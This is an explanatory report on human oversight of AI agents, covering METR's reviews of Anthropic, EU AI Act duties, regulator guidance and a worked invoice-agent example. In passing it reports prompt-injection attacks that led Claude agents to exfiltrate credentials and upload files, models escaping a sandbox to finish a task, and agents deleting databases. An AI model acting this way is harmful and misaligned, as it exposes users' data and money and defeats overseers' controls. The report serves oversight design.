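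Wider access does not guarantee that the public learns more. In November, METR published two reviews based on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

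Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing are also limiting what outside testers can do, just as models become harder to measure.

A further objection is that METR is too close to the companies it reviews. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and named METR as an example. In response, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an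 audit.

The October review is some evidence that METR would not soften its findings, since METR sharply criticised Anthropic's methods and Anthropic let the criticism stand. But one critical review cannot show what a reviewer with no such ties would have written. And although METR could report that the evidence was inadequate, it had no authority to require Anthropic to produce better evidence before using its models.

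Even a fully independent reviewer with complete access would lack an accepted standard for checking AI companies' claims about loss of control, a problem that Cotra (2026) describes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Auditors normally rely on such a standard, but AI companies do not make these claims in a form that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies do publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's conduct or only taught it to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can debate what it shows and develop standards that an auditor could later apply.

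## Who is responsible for oversight, and what does the law require?

METR could criticise Anthropic's evidence but had no power to demand better. Legislators can create legal duties and decide who bears them. The European Union's AI Act does this in unusual detail, dividing oversight between the "provider" (roughly the developer) and the deployer. Its main oversight duties do not apply yet, and many AI agents will probably fall outside them when they do.

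### What developers have to make possible

The Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as safety components of some regulated products. Developers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, lists what an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

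- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The list resembles Passi and Singh's four conditions but does not mention having enough time. A stop button seems to satisfy the last item even if an agent can delete a database before its overseer can react. A regulator could still argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a system. The item on automation bias requires only awareness, which may not change how people behave.

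Oversight measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The Act's preamble adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints it cannot override (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). Removing an agent's permission to change a database would be such a constraint, unlike Jason Lemkin's typed instruction to freeze the code.

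For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. As with the Patriot operators, separate confirmation adds little if both people rely on the same information.

Article 14 does not set a maximum miss rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. The choice of test matters because Hossain and colleagues' plainest and most informative approval screens could both pass a checklist that covered only whether a person can refuse, even though people blocked far more bad requests with the most informative screen.

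### What deployers have to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who is in charge of an agent, but not whether that person can revoke its permissions or has time to read its traces.

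Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities and the developer or distributor. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

Deployers must keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would have been long enough to investigate both the false police tip and the Medicare breach. But the duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, and the developer of a hosted agent may hold the full trace. A deployer that wants to reconstruct an incident should therefore make sure its contract with the developer gives it access to the trace.

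### Monitoring and incident reports after release

The European Commission's *Article 72* is the Act's counterpart to continuous evaluation. Developers must actively collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The article does not specify how often developers must measure performance, so the NIST workshops' question about what "continuous" means remains unanswered. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

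The European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities:

| Incident | Latest report after the developer or deployer becomes aware of it |
|---|---:|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| A widespread breach of EU law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The first report of an incident can be incomplete, but the developer must then investigate. The developer must also inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Saving the exact model version, instructions and permissions before a repair would help preserve the evidence.

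The deadlines start only when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so they do little to speed up discovery. Anthropic found its model's false police tip after 72 days and disclosed it 11 days later. If Article 73 had applied and the tip had counted as a serious incident, a report on the day of disclosure would have met the 15-day limit. Only better monitoring could have helped Anthropic find the tip sooner.

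Deployers must report serious incidents first to the developer and then to the authorities. Under the Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Freshfields, a deployer takes on the developer's reporting duties if the developer does not answer within 24 hours.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the new dates and the rules that already apply.

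| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation | Most bans have applied since February 2025 |
| Support staff in learning about AI | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Manage the risks of the most capable general-purpose models | Has applied since August 2025 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Has applied since August 2026 |
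| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | Not postponed, but probably without practical effect yet |

The last row is an inference from the legal texts. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining that category do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This suggests that developers do not yet have to monitor or report under the two articles. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

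Developers keep changing agents, so most agents will soon lose the exemption if a new model or tool counts as a significant design change. If it does not, an agent released in 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply, even if the design has not changed.

The duty to support staff learning has also become weaker. Employers originally had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, but now they have to take measures to develop it and do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

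### How far agents fall under the Act

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, which are not a separate legal category. The high-risk duties apply only to agents that meet the high-risk definition. The Commission calls its view of agents preliminary.

An agent that assesses job applicants in the EU would probably be high-risk. A coding agent that a company uses for ordinary software probably would not be, even if it can delete the company's database. Articles 14 and 26 would therefore do little about failures like those at Replit and PocketOS.

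Whether a system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends largely on the purpose its developer intends. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) advises developers to avoid promoting high-risk uses unless they mean to offer a high-risk system. A deployer that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose can become subject to the developer's duties under Article 25. The Commission's draft guidelines also treat connected systems as one when their outputs feed the same decision, so a company could not escape the rules by having one agent collect facts about applicants and another rank them.

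*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements, though no court has tested this reading. The paper recommends that developers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory would be useful whatever the law requires, because nobody can set permissions for an account they do not know the agent can reach.

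### The US test for autonomous weapons

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not contain a general requirement for a human in the loop, although people often claim that US policy does.

The directive distinguishes weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. In a supervised version, an operator can monitor and halt the engagement. According to a US government paper from 2018, the appropriate level of judgment can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. Commanders can exercise that judgment beforehand by deciding when, where and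 why to use the weapon.

Such a flexible test is hard to enforce on its own, but the directive adds concrete requirements. The department must test weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and test them again if machine learning changes how they operate. A weapon must complete an engagement within the intended time and area. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must approve covered weapons before development and again before use in the field, although the deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

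A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the British Tornado, because the Patriot crew decided to fire. The directive's requirements for training, testing and understandable controls more directly address what went wrong, though they cannot guarantee that a crew has the information it needs.

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so its test does not cover a military agent that breaks into computer networks, even if the agent chooses its own targets.

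### What the UK's financial regulator expects

On 24 November 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the regulator is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

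Firms have to work out which of an agent's activities need the FCA's authorisation. The answer can change after release, because an agent that began by explaining bank charges might later start making payments. A firm that gives its agent a new tool may therefore need legal advice as well as new tests.

*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers and has outlined good and poor practice for firms. *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) adds that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. This puts responsibility on people with the power to change an agent's budget, staffing and permissions, a power the employee monitoring the agent often lacks.

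### Whether oversight rules protect faulty systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks the output.

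Green would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a deployer could not count an approval gate as a safeguard until it had measured how many planted errors its approvers catch.

Experiments on agents partly support Green's claim about ability. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, but Hossain and colleagues' participants did much better when the screen showed the relevant facts. People's ability to oversee an agent therefore depends partly on what information the developer gives them. Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because researchers would need to know whether an agency would have rejected the same system without an overseer to reassure critics.

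### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a person who had limited control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. In one of Elish's cases, the crash of Air France Flight 447, public attention centred on the pilots' errors more than on the automation that had left them poorly prepared to take over.

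The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. An attentive operator would have had time to react, so she had some power to prevent the death. But blaming only her would leave Uber's decisions about staffing, braking and supervision unexamined.

An agent's user can end up in the same position by approving a single action. If the approval screen hides what makes the action dangerous, the record will still show that the user approved it.

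### What a named overseer can add

Supporters of oversight rules can reply that catching errors is only one reason to have an overseer. A named person with real authority can take complaints, reverse decisions and explain what the organisation did, which is useful even if that person misses most errors. Someone who overlooks a mistake among 1,000 approvals may easily correct it once a customer points it out.

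The reply works only if affected people know an AI system was involved and someone can still undo the harm. Article 26 helps with the first condition by requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system from the Act's list of uses makes or helps make decisions about them, but it does not help a stranger whom an agent contacts under an invented identity. The second condition fails if, for example, a deleted database has no backup, because a complaint cannot restore the data.

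Green's objection and this reply are compatible if organisations keep redress separate from prevention. A deployer can appoint someone to handle complaints without claiming that this person will catch dangerous actions in advance. It should hold that person responsible for failing to prevent an error only if they had the information, time and authority to prevent it.

### Who answers for a wrong payment?

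Suppose a UK payment company offers its customers an agent that another company developed. A café owner asks the agent to pay £1,840 to a supplier called Harbour Foods. The agent finds the bank details of Harbour Food Services, a company the café has never paid. The approval screen has room only for "Harbour Food…" and the amount. The owner clicks "approve", and the money goes to the wrong company.

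The owner made the final decision but could not see the mistake. The developer designed a screen that hid it, and the payment company offered the agent without a check on new recipients. A sensible division of duties would give each party the parts it can control:

| Party | Duties | Records it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Show the recipient's full name, account number and the source of the details. Make the approval valid only for that payment. Test whether people notice a wrong recipient. | The agent's version and instructions, the exact screen the owner saw, the test results, and the limitations it disclosed to the payment company |
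| Deployer (the payment company) | Limit the amounts the agent can send. Delay first payments to new recipients. Put someone in charge who can stop or recall a payment. | The permissions and limits in force, the full trace, the name and powers of the person in charge, and the times of the complaint and the recall request |
| User (the café owner) | Give a clear instruction. Compare the screen with the invoice. Report a mistake promptly. | The original request, the invoice, a copy of the approval, and the time the owner noticed the error |

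Small changes to the facts would shift responsibility. If the screen had shown the full name with a warning that the café had never paid this company, the owner would bear more responsibility. If the agent had changed the account after the click, the owner would not have approved that payment, and the fault would lie with the design of the approval gate. If the developer had supplied a 24-hour delay for new recipients and the payment company had switched it off to speed up payments, the payment company would have removed the owner's best chance to cancel.

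Who bears the loss depends on payment law, the contracts between the parties, and whether the click legally authorised this payment. The party responsible for the error may not be the one who bears the loss. The money may be recoverable if Harbour Food Services returns it or the bank acts quickly.

The parties should store these records where the agent cannot edit them, and use the same clock so that they can put events in order. The copy of the approval screen is especially important because it would show that the name was cut off, whereas a log containing only "payment approved at 14:02" would make the café owner look careless.

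## Which oversight suits which kind of task?

The law leaves much of the choice of oversight to developers and deployers, and a single agent may need several kinds. A coding agent might search files freely, have an automated reviewer check its shell commands, and need a person's approval before accessing a live database. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool.

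### Six properties that decide the choice

The most important property of a task is whether anyone can undo the harm it causes. Wang and colleagues argue that this depends on what the deployer lets the agent do, because an undo button works only if the action leaves behind what is needed to reverse it. In one incident they describe, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the member's place.

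The more harm an error would cause, the more checking is worthwhile. Suppose one action in 1,000 contains an error, and checking an action costs £2 in staff time and catches half of the errors. Checking pays for itself only if the average error costs more than £4,000 (2 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5)).

A person can contribute little if the intervention window is short or there are hundreds of actions to approve.

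The person must also be able to judge the action from what the screen shows. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code could start with approval prompts because most of its users were developers who could read commands. Claude Cowork is for general office work. Its users cannot be expected to judge a command that finds and deletes temporary files, so Anthropic ran it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own separate files.

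Finally, someone may manipulate the agent. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a check that compared the agent's actions with what the user asked for had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped the attack.

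### Matching oversight to the task

Most published schemes sort actions by one or two of these properties. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses reversibility and impact to block some actions, allow low-risk ones and send the rest to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle tier, in which the user is notified and has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel the action. This helps only users who are already at the screen, since someone who looks every five minutes would see at most one in ten notifications before the time ran out.

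*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) requires the owner's fresh approval for payments, deletions, deployments, permission changes and messages to outsiders. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that the kind of oversight can differ among such actions, but that the deployer should explicitly assign one to each.

The table below takes all six properties into account. If a task fits several rows, the deployer should start with the strictest.

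| Kind of task | Example | Oversight | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many actions, with small harm that is easy to undo | Editing files under version control | Later audit of a sample | Reasoning |
| Many actions, with danger that is visible in the action itself | Shell commands in a coding session | Automated review | Measured: Anthropic's reviewer blocked far more planted dangers than people did |
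| Few actions, with large or permanent harm and facts that fit on a screen | Paying a new supplier | Approval beforehand | Partly measured: people blocked more bad requests when they saw the relevant facts, but the benefit of asking rarely is reasoning |
| Permission depends on what the user meant | "Clean up old branches" | Approval beforehand | Partly measured: an automated reviewer did badly on such cases, but the user's advantage is reasoning |
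| Errors grow slowly and have visible signs | A long data analysis | Live supervision, then an audit of the result | Reasoning from the intervention window |
| The agent reads strangers' text and can reach secrets or money | Answering customers' emails | Automated review within fixed limits | Partly measured: attack tests support the reviewer, and its misses are the reason for the limits |
| Grave, permanent harm that nobody can judge in time | Deleting the only copy of a company's records | No delegation | Reasoning, supported by incidents |

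Each measured result covers only part of one row. To test the whole table, researchers would have to run the same tasks under different kinds of oversight and measure the harm, including harm from delays.

The number of categories is also a compromise. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* points out that broad categories block safe actions, while very narrow ones are hard to maintain.

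### Measures that make oversight easier, and what they cost

A deployer can often move a task to a less demanding row by changing what the agent can do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that limits set in advance are attractive because intervening in every action takes away the autonomy that made the agent useful, while reviewing overall patterns may reveal a harm only after it has happened. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that some developers already configure agents to prevent particular mistakes before writing a prompt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

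#### Narrow permissions

An agent should be able to reach only what its task requires. Claude Cowork can open a folder as read-only, with full access, or with permission to change files but not delete them. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a limited token for each session. Revoking that token doesn't lock the user out.

The main drawback is having to predict what the agent will need, since a missing permission stops the job. Permissions can also allow more than they appear to. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network filter allowed their address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give Claude an attacker's access key and get it to upload the user's files to the attacker's account at the same address. Anthropic now regards a permitted address as permission to use everything available there.

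#### Isolated workspaces

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network access, because a hijacked agent could use open network access to send out any password it can read, or use free access to files to break out of the sandbox and reach the network. Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, but this figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

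Isolating an agent adds startup time and another part that can fail. The first version of Cowork was unusable if its virtual machine failed at startup. Anthropic later moved the agent's control software out of the virtual machine and left inside only the code that the agent runs. Isolation also hid Cowork's activity from companies' security software, so administrators had to collect logs afterwards instead of watching live.

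#### Spending limits

Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an instruction such as "handle my travel" doesn't set a maximum price or rule out a non-refundable ticket. They recommend turning such instructions into limits on value and time that software can enforce. There should be a limit on total spending as well as on single payments, because an agent could split a large purchase into small ones. The drawback is that legitimate large purchases, which are sometimes urgent, have to wait for a person to approve them.

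#### Delayed execution

Delaying an action helps only if a person or system checks it before the delay ends. The delay also slows down harmless actions, which rules it out for work such as responding to a cyberattack. Asking for approval after an irreversible action is no substitute, and Zhu and Cai call it notification rather than control.

#### Backups the agent cannot reach

The deployer should keep backups in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for. This takes storage, as well as staff time to test restores, because an untested backup may not work. Restoring from a nightly backup can also lose up to a day's work.

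#### A stop control outside the agent

An outside stop control ends the agent's program, cuts its network connection or revokes its credentials without relying on the agent to obey. Someone has to test it regularly and be available to use it, and a mistaken stop can leave work half finished. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not help once an agent has taken an irreversible action, so a stop control works best with a delay.

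### An agent that pays suppliers' invoices

Suppose a wholesaler receives 120 invoices each working day. An agent reads them, compares each with its purchase order and delivery record, and prepares the payment. The figures in this example are illustrative.

The company can usually recover an overpayment to a regular supplier, but probably not money sent to a fraudster. Because the agent reads documents from outside the company, a fake invoice could trick it into paying a fraudster, much as a routine-looking request led a financial firm's agent to export customer records.

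The company sets these limits in payment software that the agent cannot change:

- The agent can pay only accounts on an approved list, and it cannot edit the list.
- Without a person's approval, it can pay at most £2,000 per invoice, £4,000 per supplier per week and £45,000 per day in total.
- Each payment waits until noon on the next working day.
- The software pays each invoice number from a supplier only once, so restarting the agent after a stop cannot cause a second payment.
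- The finance manager can suspend the agent's access and cancel waiting payments through the bank's website.

The limits and an automated reviewer decide which invoices reach a person:

| Invoices | Number per day | What a person does | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| New supplier or changed bank details | 4 | Phones the supplier, using a number that did not come from the invoice | 15 | 60 |
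| Over a spending limit | 10 | Approves or refuses the payment | 5 | 50 |
| Different from the order or delivery record | 12 | Finds out why | 6 | 72 |
| Routine, but flagged by the automated reviewer | 2 | Approves or refuses the payment | 5 | 10 |
| Other routine invoices | 92 | Audits five, chosen at random, before the delay ends | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | | | 212 |

A person audits five of the 120 invoices and reviews 28 others before the company pays them. This takes about three and a half hours, while checking all 120 for five minutes each would take ten. Mismatched invoices take the most time, so more accurate order records might save more work than a better reviewer would.

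The approval screen should show the invoice, the recipient's full details, the order, and earlier payments to the same supplier. Someone other than the clerk should maintain the list of approved accounts, so that one deceived employee cannot both add a fraudster's account and approve the payment. If the clerk falls behind, payments should wait. If the number of invoices doubled, the checks would take about seven hours a day, and the company would need a second clerk.

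#### When the agent can have more freedom

Zhu and Cai propose "justified delegation" as a rule of thumb. A deployer should widen an agent's authority only with evidence that the agent is competent, that its limits hold, that someone would notice a failure, and that the system can return to a safe state.

Suppose the company wants to raise the limit per invoice from £2,000 to £5,000. Six of the ten larger payments would no longer need approval, which would save 30 minutes a day, or £15 at £30 an hour. The company would also raise its daily and weekly limits to match. While people still approve these payments, the company can record what the agent would have done and count its errors.

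If these six payments average £3,000, the agent would handle £18,000 a day without approval. The expected loss would stay below the £15 saved only if fewer than 0.083% of the payments were wrong (15 ÷ 18,000). To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need about 3,600 payments without an error (3 ÷ 0.00083), which would take about 600 working days at six a day.

If the company could recover 90% of the money it paid wrongly, 360 payments would be enough, or 60 working days. Making errors easier to reverse therefore reduces the evidence needed by a factor of ten. The calculation assumes that a human approver would catch every error. Real approvers miss some, so the company gives up less protection than calculated and could accept somewhat less evidence.

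Ordinary invoices contain few frauds, so the company also has to plant some. It could switch off the bank connection and test the agent with duplicate invoices, changed bank details and instructions hidden in a document. If the agent prepared none of 60 fraudulent payments, its miss rate for frauds like these could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence.

The company should widen one limit at a time and let each extension expire after, say, 90 days unless someone renews it, so that it does not stay in place after the reason for it is gone.

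#### When the company should withdraw it

The company should decide in advance which events reduce the agent's authority, and who acts on them:

- If money reaches an account that is not on the approved list, the finance manager suspends all the agent's payments, because a fixed limit has failed.
- If the agent tries to get around a limit, for example by splitting an invoice, it can only draft payments until someone has investigated.
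- If an audit finds a wrong payment, a person again approves every invoice of that kind.
- If the developer changes the model or the company adds a tool, the earlier limits return until the agent has passed the tests again.
- If the stop control fails its monthly test, the agent makes no payments until it works.

The first two events call for action after a single case. Waiting for a statistically significant number of frauds would be far too expensive.

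### Three positions on how much autonomy to allow

#### Automated review, with people kept for rare decisions

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents Anthropic's argument for automated review. Having a person check every command keeps them involved, but it becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or many run in parallel. Vorwerck therefore argues that an automated reviewer should handle routine actions so that people can concentrate on plans and high-stakes changes.

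This position has the strongest quantitative support, at least for obvious dangers. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although they may have been more productive to begin with. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. The safety figures it published in August cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence for office work, where an action may be harder to reverse.

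#### Agents designed around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues (2026) object that developers judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and the amount of work they complete. They want the needs of overseers to count as much as the agent's capability. Similarly, Passi and Singh call for deliberate points of friction where a user can inspect the work, challenge it or change its direction. Passi and Singh also want deployers to give overseers enough time, authority and expertise, and to secure access to the records needed after an incident.

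Passi and Singh accept that reviewing every action would remove much of an agent's value, so they disagree with Anthropic mostly about where people should be involved and how much help those people should get. The weakness of this position is that few of the proposed aids have been shown to help people catch an agent's errors. Its supporters can reply that developers have invested little in testing the aids.

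#### No fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that no amount of oversight would make it acceptable to build fully autonomous agents. It defines these as agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Its scale has five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, people decide which functions exist, and the agent chooses which to use, when and how. At the fifth, the agent creates new functions by writing code.

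Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency, and asked how each changes as people give up control. More autonomy can make an agent more helpful, but it also lets errors spread further and gives attackers more to exploit. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create security holes that nobody foresaw. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against these risks, and they prefer semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control.

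In 1980, computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports keeping a human overseer who has independent information, which the Patriot crews lacked.

The paper argues that people should keep some control even over fully autonomous general AI, despite the objection that such a system could correct human errors or help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. But the analysis draws on product descriptions, surveys and earlier research, and does not measure how much harm each level causes.

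The definition is also unclear about coding agents that write and run programs inside a sandbox. They match the description of the fifth level, but they do not act beyond predefined constraints as long as the sandbox holds. The argument therefore allows many of today's coding agents under the written definition but rules them out under the scale.

The invoice agent would pass both tests, as long as it can use only the functions the company gave it. Supporters of automated review would probably approve of sending only 28 invoices to a person. Those who put the overseer first would ask whether a clerk who sees only the exceptions can still recognise a normal invoice, and might have the clerk process some invoices without the agent.

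### The factual disagreements

Supporters of automated review expect people to examine requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, but Mitchell and colleagues warn in a 2026 paper that people who rarely need to intervene lose the ability to do it well. Both effects could occur, with attention improving in the first weeks and skill declining over the following months.

The positions also differ on what automated review can replace. Anthropic's results show that an automated reviewer can outperform inattentive people on clear dangers, but not that it would outperform a well-supported person on a subtle case, such as a normal-looking invoice for goods the company never ordered.

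People also disagree about whether fixed limits will hold as agents become more capable, and Anthropic's experience gives evidence for both sides. The established isolation software it uses has been dependable, but a network filter it built itself failed, and it has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. The case for allowing agents to write and run code will get stronger if such escapes become rare, but Mitchell and colleagues' 2025 limit will be easier to justify if more capable models find new ways out faster than developers can close them.

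The size of the benefit is also disputed. A 25% increase in code changes would be valuable if the agents caused it and the changes were as good as before, but Anthropic's figure doesn't establish either. The agents were also working under a reviewer, so the figure cannot show what removing the remaining human control would add.
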